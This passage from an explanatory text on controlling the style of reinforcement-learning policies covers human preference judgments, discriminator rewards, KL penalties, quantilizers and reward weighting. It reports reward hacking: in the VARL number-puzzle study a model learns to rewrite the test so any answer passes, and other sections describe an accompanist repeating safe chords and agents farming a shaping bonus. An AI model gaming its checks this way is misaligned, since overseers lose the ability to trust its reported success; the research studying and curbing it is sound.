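People can also be wrong about their own tastes. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues found that people tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did, in a style they mistakenly believed was their own. A car that copied its owner's driving would therefore have displeased many owners. Few participants can have had much experience of automated driving at the time, and people who ride in automated cars every day may come to want something else. Still, the finding is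 a good reason to let people judge how a car drives them instead of inferring their preferences from how they drive.

Judgments can also differ without anyone being mistaken, because some passengers want a brisk ride and others a gentle one. Suppose 60% of judgments favour the gentle ride. A single reward model fits a difference of $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.4, in favour of the gentle ride. If nothing else separates the two rides, a policy that maximises this reward drives gently on every trip, even for passengers who want a brisk ride. If the judgments are evenly split, the fitted difference is zero even though every passenger has a preference, and the task reward determines which ride the policy chooses.

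Averaging separate reward models, one per person, can also give too much weight to mild preferences. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a large difference in reward means that someone chose consistently, which doesn't show that they cared a lot. A passenger who always slightly prefers the left lane could outweigh one who gets carsick on some fast corners but not on others.

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, tested both ways of merging people's views, averaging the learned rewards and pooling the choices, on simulated teachers with opposing aims. For a running robot, one teacher preferred speed and the other a slow gait that saved energy. In all four test settings, agents trained with either method made little progress for either teacher. Their own method keeps a separate reward model for each teacher and trains several policies, each balancing the two rewards differently. It performed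 nearly as well as an agent given the teachers' true rewards.

The comparison somewhat favours their method because it scored each teacher's satisfaction by the policy that served that teacher best, so a method with six policies had six chances and an averaged agent had one. But people would use the method this way in practice, each picking a policy from the set. In a small trial with real judgments, two of the researchers acted as teachers, one asking for speed and the other for calm, low-effort motion. Each made 200 choices in under half an hour. A policy trained only on the first teacher's choices took long, bounding strides, and one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground.

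Offering a set of policies works for a private car or a personal assistant, where each user can choose one. On a bus, passengers who prefer brisk driving share a ride with those who prefer gentle driving, so someone still has to decide whose preference counts for more.

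## Learning style from human examples

People can often show a style more easily than they can describe it. An actor can shuffle like a zombie for 18 seconds, and a programmer's old bug fixes show how that programmer edits code. The simplest way to use such demonstrations is imitation learning, which trains a policy to do what the person did in the same situation. But the resulting policy is often worse at the task than the person. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) notes that in complex strategy games, policies trained to imitate experts play much worse than the experts.

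Training can keep the task reward and take only the style from human demonstrations. One approach trains a discriminator, a network that distinguishes human examples from the policy's output, and rewards the policy when the discriminator classifies its output as human. Another penalizes the policy when its choices differ from people's.

### Motion that passes for an actor's

*AMP*, short for "adversarial motion priors", uses a discriminator to animate simulated characters. The developer supplies recorded clips in the desired style, with no labels. The character attempts its task using its current policy, and the discriminator then receives pairs of successive poses, some from the clips and some from the character. It learns to give the clips a score of 1 and the character a score of −1, by minimising

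$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{clips}}\big[(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(D(s,s')+1)^2\big]$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the two poses and $D$ is the score. The method turns each score into a style reward between 0 and 1:

$$r^S=\max\big[0,\;1-0.25\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big]$$

A movement that scores 1 receives the full style reward of 1, one that scores 0 receives 0.75, and one that scores −1 receives nothing. The policy trains on half the task reward plus half the style reward. The discriminator then trains on the character's new attempts. As the obvious differences from the human examples disappear, the discriminator must rely on subtler ones.

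The discriminator compares poses rather than motor commands because a film of an actor doesn't record the forces in the actor's muscles. It also receives no information about the task, so one style reward can serve several tasks. Two successive poses cover only a moment, so the choice of inputs matters. Without joint speeds among the inputs, a character that was supposed to roll tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. The researchers also penalized the discriminator for changing its score too sharply near real examples. Without this penalty, training was unstable and the final motion had visible flaws.

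A character trained on separate clips of walking and punching learned to walk up to a target and hit it, although no clip showed both actions. Another character, trained on 434 seconds of clips from eight actors, walked, jogged or ran depending on the speed it had to reach. The task was then repeated with a narrower set of clips. The highest possible task return is 1.

| Clips | Task return at target speeds of 1–5 m/s |
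|---|---|
| Walking, jogging and running | 0.90 |
| Running only | 0.63 |
| Walking only | 0.46 |

A character trained only on walking clips never learned to run, so it could not reach the higher speeds. Adding more clips does not fully solve this, because policies trained this way tend to copy a few of the movements and ignore others that might suit the task better.

When two sets of clips suit the same task, the original method may settle on the easier style or blend the two. *Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning* (Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues, 2022) lets researchers choose the style. It gives each style its own clips and discriminator, and adds an input that selects which style the policy uses. A real robot with wheels on its four legs learned to walk, duck under a table, and stand up on its hind legs. The policy that learned all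 three skills did each about as well as policies that learned fewer, though it took longer to train.

Sitting back down was harder for the robot than standing up. When trained with only a task reward, it fell forward onto straight front legs, and the impact overloaded its joints. Vollenweider and colleagues recorded the robot standing up and used the reversed recording as the example for sitting down. The robot then squatted before tipping forward, which softened the landing and protected its joints. A useful demonstration therefore need not show a person or even the right task.

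### Rewarding answers that are both correct and human-like

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, bring a discriminator to RLVR. Their method, VARL, needs a checker for correctness and a set of human answers. The reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,y)=\mathbf{1}[y\equiv y^*]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

The first factor is the ordinary RLVR reward for correctness. The second is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the answer, based on selected features $\phi(y)$.

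Multiplying the task reward by the style score makes style secondary. A correct bug fix that looks 20% likely to be human-written earns 0.2, while a wrong one that looks 90% likely earns nothing. Adding them would give the wrong fix 0.9, close to the 1.2 for the correct one. Multiplying also removes the need for a weight to balance the two.

This priority holds for single answers but not for average reward. A policy's average reward is its pass rate times the average discriminator score of its correct answers. A policy that passes 80% of the time with an average score of 0.3 earns 0.24, while one that passes 60% of the time with an average score of 0.5 earns 0.30. If human-like fixes were harder to get right, training could therefore make the policy's style more human-like but its answers less accurate.

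The discriminator also discourages a policy from always using the same style. Suppose people fix 90% of bugs with a small edit and 10% with a rewrite, while the model does the reverse. An ideal discriminator compares how often each kind of fix comes from people and from the model:

$$D(\text{small edit})=\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1}=0.9,\qquad D(\text{rewrite})=\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9}=0.1$$

Small edits now score nine times as high as rewrites. If the model overcorrected and made only small edits, the score for small edits would fall to $0.9/1.9$, or about 0.47, and a rewrite would score 1. Both score 0.5 when the model uses each kind of fix as often as people do.

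A discriminator that becomes too good gives every answer a score near zero, so its scores don't indicate which changes would help the policy. Damani and colleagues therefore pause its training whenever it correctly classifies at least 80% of the latest batch. They also keep training it on older answers, so that it still detects tricks the policy used earlier. These measures reduced but did not eliminate the instability in training.

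### Choosing what to compare

A discriminator can use any difference between human and model text, including ones nobody cares about. When Damani and colleagues gave it whole stories, it relied heavily on their length. The policy kept changing the length of its stories in response, and the quality reward fell. The researchers then had another language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the discriminator only the summary. Training became steadier and the reward rose.

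The other tasks needed simpler features. For bug fixing, the researchers removed the model's reasoning and kept the code, because the human examples contained only finished code. A developer can choose features to specify which parts of human writing matter, but the discriminator cannot preserve a quality that the features leave out.

### Bug fixes, stories and a flawed test

Damani and colleagues tested VARL on three tasks. The scores in the table are accuracy for the bug and puzzle tasks, and win rate against a human-written story for the writing task.

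| Task | Before VARL | After VARL | Result of plain RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 50% | 65% | Similar accuracy, with much larger edits |
| Writing stories | 2% | 22% | Slightly more wins, with less variety |
| Number puzzles with a flawed test | 20% | 60% | Cheating in over 96% of answers |

The bug-fixing task used 22,000 faulty programs from coding competitions, each with a human fix. The model was prompted to correct the code instead of rewriting everything, but when trained with RLVR it still learned to rewrite programs from scratch. The model trained with VARL made edits about as large as people's. One program saved the result of a Python command that returns nothing and used the wrong symbol for powers. The VARL model fixed both mistakes and left the rest almost unchanged. A model that only imitated human fixes corrected the power symbol but missed the other mistake, while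 the RLVR model replaced the program with a new one that was also wrong.

This result addresses one of the complaints about patches that pass their tests, since small edits are easier to review. But competition code rarely has to be maintained for years, and Damani and colleagues measured style only by the size of the edit. They did not ask maintainers whether they would merge the fixes.

For stories, the "checker" was a language model that compared each story with a human one. A different model judged the final results, which reduces the risk that the policy had learned only what the first model favored. RLVR won slightly more often than VARL, but over half its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% of RLVR's stories were overwritten, a fault nearly absent with the other methods. VARL's mix of styles was closer to that of the human stories, but it still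 lost to the human story in nearly four out of five comparisons. No human readers judged the stories.

In the number puzzles, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 56 from 2, 29 and 54 ($54/2+29$). It could cheat because it returned both a solution file and a test file, and training ran the returned test. The model trained with RLVR learned to change the test so that any answer passed. The model trained with VARL also began to cheat early in training, but its cheating rate soon fell and ended at about 1%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator recognised it as typical of the model, so cheating stopped earning much reward.

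The demonstrations for this task came from another AI model, and about 10% of them cheated too. VARL therefore cheated less often than a model that imitated them exactly would have. Multiplying the rewards mattered more here than in bug fixing, because a cheating answer passed the flawed test and would have kept the reward for passing if the rewards had been added.

Damani and colleagues also tried imitation alone and the discriminator reward alone in all three tasks. Neither improved the task score much. The discriminator measured whether a fix looked human, not whether it worked, so the correctness check was still essential.

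### An accompanist that repeated itself

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, used a discriminator to make an AI accompanist less repetitive. The model plays chords while a person plays a melody, and has to choose each chord without knowing the next note. Reinforcement learning that rewarded harmony taught it to repeat a few safe chords, which fit the melody but made the accompaniment dull.

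The researchers added a reward for chord sequences that a discriminator scored as similar to those in real songs. The discriminator received only the chords, so fitting them to the melody still depended on the harmony reward. In tests on recorded melodies, the harmony score was the share of time that the melody note belonged to the current chord. The diversity score estimated how many distinct chord patterns the model used.

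| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of songs | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost diversity without reducing harmony. But doubling the weight of its style reward lowered harmony to 0.456 and did not increase diversity.

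Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems without knowing which was which. The model with the discriminator had the highest average rating for harmony, speed of adaptation and the player's sense of control. Its lead over ReaLchords, an earlier reinforcement learning system, was statistically significant only for adaptation and control. One musician complained that ReaLchords "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

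The new system also differed from ReaLchords in its training songs and in a term that encouraged varied choices, so the musicians' ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator. In the tests on recorded melodies, Wu and colleagues isolated that effect by removing only the discriminator reward. Together, the two results are good evidence that the discriminator helped, although the sample of musicians was small, with twelve people playing for a few minutes per system.

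### A penalty for leaving human behaviour

The KL penalty from RLHF can also preserve a style, and it needs no discriminator. Researchers first train a policy $h$ to predict what people do, and the penalty then holds the new policy $\pi$ near $h$. For a single choice between actions, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,h)$$

The best policy has a simple form:

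$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{h(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b h(b)\,e^{r(b)/\beta}$$

Each action starts with its human probability, gains a factor that grows with its reward, and is then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this is the maximum, substitute the formula for $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the total is highest when the divergence is zero. This happens only when $\pi=\pi^*$.

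Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, and only B earns a reward of 1. B's new share is

$$\pi^*(B)=\frac{0.1\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.9+0.1\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 54.6 | 86% |

When two actions earn the same reward, the policy chooses between them in the same proportions as people do. This breaks ties without anyone having to define the preferred style. Small task advantages also no longer produce extreme results. The jerkiest cup-carrying arm had a return only 0.0144 higher than the smoothest. If people moved jerkily in 5% of deliveries and smoothly in the rest, a policy with $\beta=0.25$ would move jerkily in about 5.3%, whereas a pure maximiser would always move jerkily.

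The penalty is much less effective when an undesirable action earns a large extra reward. Damani and colleagues tested it on the puzzles with the flawed test, using it to keep the model close to one trained to imitate the demonstrations. Even with the strongest penalty they tried, $\beta=0.01$, the model cheated in over 96% of answers. They point out that the penalty compares answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a cheating answer can share many tokens with an honest one.

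The strength of the penalty probably mattered too. If the imitating model cheated in 1% of its answers, a policy that always cheated in the same way would have a KL divergence from that model of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. With $\beta=0.01$, the penalty would be 0.046, while passing the test earned a reward of 1. A much larger $\beta$ would discourage cheating more but also hold back honest improvement.

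### Strong and human-like play

In games, moderately favouring human choices can make a policy both stronger and more human-like. Jacob and colleagues started with Maia, a family of chess models that imitate players at particular levels. The version based on players rated 1900–1999 predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. They added a search over possible moves and replies that gives extra weight to moves with high probability under the human model. Earlier mathematical work had shown that this kind of search approximately solves an objective with a KL penalty.

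With the best setting, the search predicted 54.3% of human moves in chess. When it gave too little weight to the human model, its accuracy fell to 52.4%, below that of imitation alone. In Go, the search raised another human model's accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%. Some settings predicted human moves better than the original model did and also beat it in more than 90% of games. A likely reason is that strong players plan ahead, which a model that only copies their moves does poorly.

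For Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game in which everyone moves at once, Jacob and colleagues developed an algorithm called piKL. It searches for good moves against the other players while penalizing each player for departing from a human policy. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, plays the same role as $\beta$. In the long run, the KL divergence from the human policy cannot exceed the largest possible reward divided by $\lambda$.

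With $\lambda=0.1$, piKL predicted human moves about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of the imitation policy. With $\lambda=0.001$, it scored about 5% more than a search with no penalty and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately. However, move prediction is a narrow test of style, because a program could choose common human moves and still feel strange to play against.

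Following human conventions can also be part of doing a task well. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes DORA, an agent that learned without human data. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but it plays the full game poorly with agents other than itself. It had learned habits that worked among copies of itself, while success in the full game depends on how other players behave. Jacob and colleagues give a similar example from traffic, where a car at a four-way stop has to follow the convention that other drivers already use.

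### Driving with other people

Driving researchers now combine human recordings with self-play, in which many simulated cars learn by driving among copies of the same policy. According to *SPACeR* (2025), rewards for reaching a goal and avoiding collisions can lead to unnatural acceleration and overly sharp manoeuvres. To address this, *SPACeR* rewards actions that are likely under a model of human driving and adds a KL penalty at every step.

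*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies a similar penalty during 20 billion steps of self-play, in the situations the policy itself reaches rather than only those in the recordings. This matters because a policy can look human in every recorded situation and still behave oddly in a new one. However, the human model has less data on new situations, so its guidance there is less reliable.

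This method reverses the order of the two policies in the penalty, using $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(h\,\|\,\pi)$ instead of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,h)$. The reversed penalty is very large when the learned policy almost never does something people often do. Suppose only B earns a reward, as before, and $\beta$ is 0.05. The share of A, the usual human choice, falls to about two in a hundred million under the original penalty, but only to about 4.5% under the reversed one. This can preserve a variety of human driving styles, but it also preserves common human mistakes.

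### Quantilizers

A KL penalty can still allow a rare action to become very common if its reward is high enough. This is dangerous when the reward doesn't account for a serious harm. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. It introduces an alternative called a quantilizer, by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor.

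A quantilizer ranks possible human actions by reward, keeps the top fraction $q$ of human behaviour, and picks an action from it at random, with probability proportional to how often people take that action. With $q=0.1$, a robot arm could generate 100 human-like ways of delivering a cup, keep the ten with the highest task return, and choose one at random. Setting $q=1$ gives pure imitation, while a very small $q$ approaches ordinary maximisation.

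No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under human behaviour. Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be a cost that the reward leaves out, and let $Q$ be the quantilizer's policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_aQ(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{h(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_h[c]$$

If people cut off another driver on 1% of trips, a quantilizer choosing whole trips with $q=0.1$ will do so on at most 10%. This limit holds even if the reward omits rudeness and nobody knows that it matters. A KL-regularised policy with rewards between 0 and 1 has a similar limit, but it is $e^{1/\beta}$ times the human rate, a factor of about 55 at $\beta=0.25$ and 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. The quantilizer's limit does not depend on the size of the reward.

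The right value of $q$ depends on how much reward can be gained and how much hidden harm human behaviour already causes. Suppose the rewards of human actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average hidden harm of human behaviour is 0.01.

| $q$ | Average reward | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.01 | 0.490 |
| 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.10 | 0.850 |
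| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1.00 | −0.005 |

Narrowing a quantilizer's choices from the top 10% of human examples to the top 1% gains little reward but makes the possible hidden harm ten times as large. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains that no other method can match the quantilizer's guaranteed limit on this harm when the reward leaves out only harms. If the reward also leaves out large benefits, a quantilizer might make those benefits rarer, and only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. The essay adds that the task must be one where doing slightly better than a person is good enough, and that experiments are still needed to show whether realistic tasks meet the conditions.

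The limit also weakens when a quantilizer makes many separate decisions. With $q=0.1$, a sequence of three actions can become up to $10^3=1{,}000$ times as likely as it was under human behaviour. Applying the method once to the whole sequence keeps the factor at 10, but the system must then generate and compare complete human-like plans. For a long task, the system may need a great many samples to find a plan that is much better than average.

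### When the examples are the problem

Discriminators and KL penalties both favour behaviour that is common in the human examples, so they can preserve bad habits. If most drivers in the recordings follow too closely, a policy that keeps a safe distance will look less human. Filtering the examples can help, and Damani and colleagues, for instance, used only highly rated stories. But someone has to judge the examples and may miss a fault that matters.

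The same pull can hold back real improvements. If human drivers had used GT Sophy's unfamiliar racing line in 0.1% of laps, and only that line earned a reward of 1, a KL-regularised policy with $\beta=0.25$ would use it in only about 5% of laps. If the human model gave the line zero probability, the policy would never use it, and neither would a quantilizer, which chooses only among things people might do.

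Demonstrations can also show how people behave but not what they want from a machine, as with the people who preferred a car that drove more defensively than they did. They may also conflict with the task, as the walking clips did at higher speeds.

The number of examples needed varies widely. *AMP* learned a recognisable zombie walk from a single 18-second clip, while VARL used 15,000 to 25,000 examples for each task. A walk repeats a few movements, but bug fixes vary with the program and stories vary with the prompt. When examples are scarce, a discriminator may treat their accidental features as part of the style. VARL would probably work less well for a team with only 50 patches in its preferred style than it did in these experiments.

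Examples from another setting can also mislead. Songs in a collection have few wrong notes, so they contain almost no examples of recovering from one. Wu and colleagues give this as a reason why an accompaniment model that only imitates songs struggles when it plays live. An actor's movement may be physically impossible for a character with a different body. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) starts from a model of driving in one city and trains it by self-play in another, with a KL penalty that keeps useful habits while allowing some to change. However, the penalty doesn't distinguish local habits from general ones. Stopping for pedestrians should carry over to a new city, but an unwritten rule about who goes first at a junction may not, and recordings from the first city don't show the difference.

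## What a weighted style term does to the task

Once developers have a style reward, whether they wrote it by hand or learned it from people, they usually multiply it by a weight $w$ and add it to the task reward:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+w\,r_t^{\text{style}}$$

Returns are sums of rewards, so adding a weighted style term to the reward makes the training objective $J_{\text{task}}+w\,J_{\text{style}}$. GT Sophy's hand-tuned penalties worked this way. *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), a study of four-legged robots, also uses such a reward, combining terms for following commands with terms against bouncing, excessive force and abrupt changes of action. *ReLoco* (2026) trains a humanoid to walk and to get up after a fall. Where its style reward applies, task and style each have a weight of one half, as they did in *AMP*.

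Most methods use weighted sums because they are simple, according to *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for policies with several objectives. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise such a sum without modification. But someone has to choose the weight, and a small change to it may leave the best policy unchanged or replace it with a completely different one.

### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

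The safest extra reward would be one that could never change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to build one. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives every state a number. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

This is the potential-based shaping that the Microsoft team used on its wall-scraping agent. Let $F_t$ be the extra reward at step $t$. Over a whole run the terms cancel, because the potential added at one step is subtracted again at the next:

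$$F_0+\gamma F_1+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}F_{T-1}=\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

In a task that ends, designers set the potential of every final state to zero. The total shaping reward is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, regardless of which states the agent visits in between.

Suppose $\Phi$ is a game character's distance from the nearest wall, in metres, and the character starts 2 metres away. It can reach the goal in three steps, either along the wall or through the middle of the room.

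| Path | Distances before each step | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total ($\gamma=0.99$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the wall | 2, 0, 0 | −2, 0, 0 | −2 |
| Through the middle | 2, 3, 3 | 0.97, −0.03, −3 | −2 |

The central path earns a bonus at first and loses all of it on arrival. Every policy gains or loses the same amount from a given start, so their ranking does not change. Policies that tied before still tie, so this kind of bonus cannot break a tie in favour of the more graceful one.

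Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: apart from rescaling, any other kind of change to the reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. A designer can rule this out only by knowing more about the environment, as Bahrpeyma (2026) also stresses in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A term that can enforce a style therefore has no general guarantee of leaving the task undisturbed.

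Potential-based shaping can still affect training. Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. Later experience can correct those estimates, but if training stops early, some of their effect may remain in the policy, as may have happened with the Microsoft agent.

The hint can also be bad. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a line of lava through a single gap. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. A potential based on straight-line distance to the goal did not, and it more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. This second potential was negative until the run ended, when it became zero. Stepping into the lava ended the run, so halfway to the goal it earned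 about 0.5 immediately, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Dying gave no advantage over the whole run, but agents early in training had not yet learned that.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus that rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. An agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by going back and forth between two squares, earning about 2 in discounted reward, on the same order as reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task. Rewarding every graceful step carries a similar risk, since a robot can keep collecting the reward without ever reaching the goal.

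Engineers mostly accept the risk that a weighted style term will change the optimal policy. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a case study of a running humanoid, most successes in robot learning have relied on direct reward terms, which don't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

### How much of the task can be lost

Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), in *IncentRL*, bound the damage to the task. They subtract a weighted penalty $w\,c(s,a)$ from the task reward, where $c$ is the KL divergence between the outcomes of an action and the outcomes the designer prefers. The bounds hold for any fixed penalty between 0 and some maximum $C_{\max}$, so they also cover a penalty for jerky movement.

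Let $\pi_0$ be the best policy for the task alone and $\pi_w$ the best policy once the penalty counts. Let $C(\pi)$ be the discounted total of the penalty that a policy incurs on average. Then

$$0\le J_{\text{task}}(\pi_0)-J_{\text{task}}(\pi_w)\le w\,\big[C(\pi_0)-C(\pi_w)\big]\le\frac{w\,C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The middle step holds because $\pi_w$ maximizes the combined score. If its loss in task return relative to $\pi_0$ were greater than the weight times its reduction in penalty, $\pi_0$ would have the higher combined score. The weight is therefore the most task return that $\pi_w$ can lose per unit reduction in penalty.

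The final limit, $w\,C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, can be computed without knowing either policy, but it can be very loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a penalty of at most 1 per step, it equals $100w$. The cup-carrying arm could earn a return of at most 0.366, so for any weight above about 0.0037 the limit does not rule out losing the entire task return.

Wu and colleagues also give a condition under which the best policy does not change at all. Suppose every state has a single best action, and let $\Delta$ be the smallest amount of return that choosing any other action would cost. The best policy for the task stays best if

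$$\frac{w\,C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}<\Delta$$

A designer who wants to change the style of the best policy needs a weight above this level, unless actions tie on task reward. In one of their examples, two actions both earn a task reward of 1 but have penalties of about 0.29 and 1.39, so any positive weight makes the second one worse. Even a tiny weight can therefore select the preferred style among equally good policies, which potential-based shaping cannot do.

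At the other extreme, the weight grows without limit. If the task reward per step never exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, and $C_{\min}$ is the lowest total penalty that any policy can achieve, then

$$C(\pi_w)-C_{\min}\le\frac{2R_{\max}}{w(1-\gamma)}$$

Doubling the weight halves the right-hand side. In the limit of large weight, the policy has the lowest possible penalty, and task reward matters only for choosing among policies with that penalty.

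A one-step example shows how sudden the change can be. There are two possible outcomes, and the designer would like the first to occur three-quarters of the time and the second one-quarter. One action produces exactly this mixture and earns no task reward, so its combined score is always 0. The other always produces the second outcome and earns a task reward of 1. Its penalty is $\ln(1/0.25)=\ln 4$, or about 1.386, so its combined score is

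$$1-1.386\,w$$

This reaches zero at $w=1/\ln 4\approx 0.72$. As $w$ rises past this point, the best policy's task reward drops abruptly from its full value to zero.

Wu and colleagues present these proofs as standard results and their experiments as descriptive. In the main experiment, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Averaged over three training runs, it succeeded 98% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.01 and 90.5% of the time without the penalty. The experiment gives little information about style, because the penalty was a function of distance to a target, with no human preferences involved, and the researchers did not compare it with a plain distance penalty.

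### A compromise that no weight selects

Starting with a small weight and gradually raising it may not give a designer the right balance between task and style. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible policies, each with a score for task and a score for style.

| Policy | Task | Style | Total at $w=0.3$ | Total at $w=0.6$ | Total at $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
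| Middling | 7 | 4 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 11 |
| Gentle | 4 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 14 |

The hurried policy is best at any weight $w$ below 0.6, and the gentle one at any weight above it. The middling policy is never best, because it beats the hurried policy only when $7+4w>10$, which requires a weight above 0.75, and beats the gentle one only when $7+4w>4+10w$, which requires a weight below 0.5. As a designer raises the weight, the best policy's task score stays the same until the weight passes 0.6, then drops by six points.

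Yet the middling policy has no obvious flaw. Like the other two, it is on the Pareto front, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on both scores and better on one. Switching between any two of the three raises one score and lowers the other. A clumsy policy scoring (6, 3) would not be on the front, because the middling policy beats it on both scores.

When both weights are positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is always on the front. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses this classical result in its proofs. The method therefore never selects the clumsy policy, but it finds only the parts of the front that bulge outwards. On a graph of the two scores, a straight line from the hurried policy to the gentle one passes through (7, 5). The middling policy is below that line at (7, 4), so no choice of weights selects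 it. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives a similar example from research on fair decisions, in which three policies are on the front and a weighted sum can find only two.

The line also suggests a way around the problem. A robot that tosses a coin before each delivery, and is hurried on heads and gentle on tails, averages (7, 5), which beats the middling policy on style and equals it on the task. If only averages matter, the middling policy is unnecessary. But the person at the table experiences each delivery separately, and might well prefer deliveries that are always decent to ones that are rough half the time.

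The cup-carrying arm has the same problem in a milder form. If each point of smoothness adds $w$ to the arm's return, the discount makes each extra point reduce task return slightly less than the one before. So if the first point increases the total return, all the others do too. The best arm is completely jerky when $w$ is below about 0.00144 and completely smooth when $w$ is above that, and no weight makes a smoothness of 5 the single best choice.

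Other ways of combining the scores can select the middling policy. The Chebyshev rule compares each policy's scores with the best available score on each objective and picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. If task shortfalls count double, the largest shortfalls are 10 for hurried, 6 for middling and 12 for gentle, so the rule picks middling. Requiring a task score of at least 7 would also select it.

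These rules are harder to use in training. The Chebyshev rule requires the best available scores, which the learner usually has to estimate during training. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested it alongside weighted sums in two small environments, one of them a game in which a submarine trades the value of treasure against the time taken to reach it. Both rules often lost good policies found earlier in training, and both favoured certain parts of the front. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several nonlinear rules with a widely used training algorithm and describes how they failed. For example, one made the learning signal too noisy for the algorithm to control.

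### Finding a usable weight

The style weight alone is a poor measure of the balance between task and style. Multiplying the task reward and the weight by the same constant leaves the best policy unchanged, as Wu and colleagues point out, so a weight of 1 does not mean that task and style are equally important. Even when the two rewards are weighted equally, one can have more influence on which policy is best if it varies much more between policies than the other.

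Developers often try several weights. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) tested seven gait weights from 0 to 2.5 for a four-legged robot, and 0.5 worked best. Increasing the penalty for instability improved the robot's tracking of commands up to a weight of 10, but became destructive at 12. Raising the weight on tracking increased the total reward but made the tracking worse. Comparing weights by total reward can easily mislead a designer, because changing a weight also changes how the total is calculated.

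*Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) found a similar effect in simulated human arms. A penalty on effort tended to lower the success rate once its weight reached about 2, though the exact threshold depended on how the researchers measured effort.

A style term can also improve task performance. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated off-road robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They fitted a reward model to 350 human comparisons of the robot's paths, in which people preferred short, smooth paths well clear of obstacles. Adding this reward with a weight of 0.2 raised the success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%.

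A style term can improve an imperfectly trained policy's task performance, even though adding a penalty or bonus cannot raise the highest possible task return. The robot trained on the task reward alone still failed a third of the time, so it had room to improve, and keeping clear of obstacles also prevents collisions. Doubling the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 changed the success rate by less than seven percentage points in either direction, while changes to how the researchers trained the reward model moved it by up to 17. The samples were small, with 30 runs per method.

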